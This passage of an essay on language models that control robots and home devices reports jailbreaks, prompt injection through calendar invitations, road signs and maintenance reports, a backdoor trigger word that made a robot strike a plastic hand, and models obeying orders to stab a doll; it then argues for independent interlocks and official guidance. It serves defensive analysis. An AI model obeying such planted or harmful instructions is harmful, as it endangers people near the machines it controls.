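A model can also fail to recognise danger when its own operator gives the order. Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes a test by an American company that evaluates robot safety. Five advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each set to its highest reasoning level, controlled a pair of robot arms. The testers ordered the models to do dangerous things, such as stabbing a baby doll or pouring water into a toaster.

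The models attempted the task in 27% of trials with clear pictures, about 88% with blurred ones, and 97% when the testers had edited the pictures to disguise the dangerous objects, for example by changing the doll into an apple.

The 97% figure is the least damning, because a model that sees an apple has no reason to refuse to cut it, and better judgement would not help. The 88% figure is more worrying, because a dirty lens could blur the view without any attacker. In both cases, a model could accept a hijacker's order that it would have refused with a clear view.

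Two other attacks on robots did not use planted text, so a defence against planted text alone would not have stopped them. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes a jailbreak in which robots refused to hit someone, but their safeguards failed when the researchers presented the requests as dialogue for a film. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* reports that researchers at Binghamton University tampered with the model itself. When a request to cut an apple ended with a secret trigger word, the robot brought a plastic knife down on a plastic hand.

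### The comparison with the Jeep

In 2015, security researchers remotely attacked a Jeep Cherokee. Nassi and colleagues credit that attack and two academic papers with changing how people saw the security of connected cars. They hoped their own attack, which used calendar invitations, would be a similar "wake-up call" about the security of language models before companies put them into autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

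The Gemini attack was less dangerous than the Jeep attack on the study's own scale, which ranks opening a window below hijacking a car for physical safety, and controlling a boiler or lights lower still. The Jeep attack reached the steering and brakes, while Gemini could operate only the devices the homeowner had connected to it, and each device still worked as its maker intended.

The invitation is the more worrying of the two in how little the attacker has to do. Attacking a car through its software requires finding flaws in that software, whereas the invitation worked through functions that the assistant was supposed to have.

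An attack on Unitree's humanoid robots is a closer parallel to the Jeep. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used prompt injection on the robots' AI agent to run their own programs with root access, the highest level of control over the robot's computer. This access went far beyond the functions an owner had chosen to connect.

But the language model was only one of several ways to take over these robots. Qu and colleagues could also use a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the researcher Olivier Laflamme used two ordinary flaws to gain root access to any G1 within Bluetooth range, and the compromised robot could then attack others nearby. Removing the language model would have left these robots open to takeover, so securing them also requires the kind of repairs that cars needed.

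### Official advice on industrial control

Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks. On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies included the FBI and NSA in the United States, the Australian Signals Directorate and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

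CISA and its partner agencies expect AI in such places to save money, raise efficiency and improve decisions, and they do not oppose its use. They also warn that process models can drift and that safety processes can be bypassed. A process model drifts when the plant changes and the model's predictions no longer fit, for instance because a pipe has gradually narrowed. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* reports a broader warning that badly governed AI could create new ways for safety-critical sites to fail or be attacked.

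The warning about bypasses applies especially to language models, because text written by outsiders can influence their decisions. Suppose a waterworks has an assistant that reads contractors' maintenance reports and can silence alarms. An attacker could add a line to one report telling the assistant that a pump's high-pressure alarm is faulty and should be switched off. If the assistant could only summarise the reports, the operator might read something false, but the alarm would still sound when the pressure rose.

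A plant can therefore use a language model to search manuals or suggest a repair without letting it control whether a protective action happens. This separation also protects against mistakes the model makes without an attacker's involvement. The plant loses little by it, because protective actions are usually simple and gain nothing from a model's ability to handle language.

The experiments with signs, notes and spoken phrases did not involve industrial plants, so the size of the risk there is unknown. The guidance is advisory. NCSC New Zealand's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes it as practical information for critical infrastructure owners and operators, who still have to decide what to connect.

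### A thermostat that no assistant can override

An interlock is a device that stops a machine from doing something dangerous, whatever its controller commands. It is independent if it has its own sensor and its own means of stopping the machine, and if the controller cannot change its settings.

Suppose Ana's boiler holds 150 litres of water at 20°C and has a 2.5-kilowatt heating element. An attacker makes Gemini switch it on while she is away for the weekend. Warming 150 litres by one degree takes about 0.174 kilowatt-hours, so the temperature rises by

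2.5 / 0.174 ≈ 14°C an hour.

The water reaches 60°C in just under three hours. If nothing stopped the heating and no heat escaped, it would reach boiling point in less than six hours.

A mechanical thermostat prevents this. It is a switch that opens when the water reaches a set temperature, and it sits in the same circuit as the switch that Gemini controls. Current flows only if both are closed:

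heating = (Gemini's switch is on) AND (the water is below 60°C).

At 60°C the thermostat opens and the heating stops. The attacker can make Gemini repeat the command, but this can't override the thermostat, which has no way to receive commands. Ana pays for about seven kilowatt-hours of electricity, plus whatever it took to keep the water warm. Nassi and colleagues also estimate that the boiler attack would cost less than $100, even if the owner is away and takes days to notice.

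The temperature limit has to be one that a person can change only at the boiler. A networked thermostat would not give the same protection, because if Gemini can change its target temperature, a hijacked Gemini can too.

The small car in *CHAI* could have had similar protection from a distance sensor wired to cut the motor when something was close ahead. This would have prevented a collision even if the sign misled the model. The Unitree robot dog can avoid obstacles, but BT6 found a software command that turns this off, so the feature is not an independent interlock.

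An interlock also needs a sensor whose readings the attacker can't falsify. Dorzhiev sent false distance readings to his simulated robot, and the model controlling it reacted as he wanted in every run. He acknowledges that an attacker with that much access could have driven the motors directly. An interlock that relied on the same readings would have failed too.

Interlocks work best when the danger is a quantity that a simple sensor can measure, such as temperature, pressure or distance. They are less suited to hazards such as a robot serving bleach instead of lemonade, which a simple switch cannot distinguish. Stopping the machine must also be safe, as it is for a boiler but not for a drone in the air. Some useful work requires what an interlock would forbid. A robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient, so its designer can limit its force but cannot keep it at a distance.

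### The case for giving language models control

Despite their results, Burbano and colleagues do not want to remove language models from robots. Engineers cannot write a rule or collect training examples for every unusual situation, and a model with some common sense may handle the ones they did not foresee. Some of these situations require reading signs, so a car that ignored all text would create other dangers. The researchers point to videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with road workers who hold up signs.

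They also reject the idea that a machine should obey only approved people. This can work in a home, where a few people have the right to give orders, but a car on a public street has to respond to road workers whom nobody has approved in advance. A home is therefore easier to secure than a street, and also less dangerous.

Control by ordinary speech could let a disabled person who can't get out of bed unaided raise the shutters or turn up the heating without waiting for a carer. Older voice assistants can do this with set commands, but a language model can also understand requests phrased in unexpected ways. Safeguards can reduce this benefit. A confirmation that appears only on a screen may shut out a blind user, whereas a safeguard such as the boiler's thermostat needs no response from the user.

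Nobody has publicly reported an injury caused by planted text that hijacked a language model. How reassuring this is depends on how much the machines have been running. When no injury has occurred in n hours of use, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at

3 / n injuries per hour.

If 10,000 machines had each run for 1,000 hours, n would be 10 million and the limit would be about one injury in 3.3 million hours. Those figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the actual limit without the real ones. The rule also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is reasonable for accidental mistakes by the same machines in the same conditions, but attackers may wait until there are enough machines to be worth attacking.

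False road signs can mislead human drivers too, as supporters can fairly point out, but a driver who sees people on a crossing will normally stop whatever a sign tells them to do. In one of the *CHAI* tests, GPT-4o correctly chose to brake when it received an image of pedestrians crossing the road. When the image also included a sign telling it to turn left, it chose to turn, although the pedestrians were still crossing, and explained that this followed the traffic signals.
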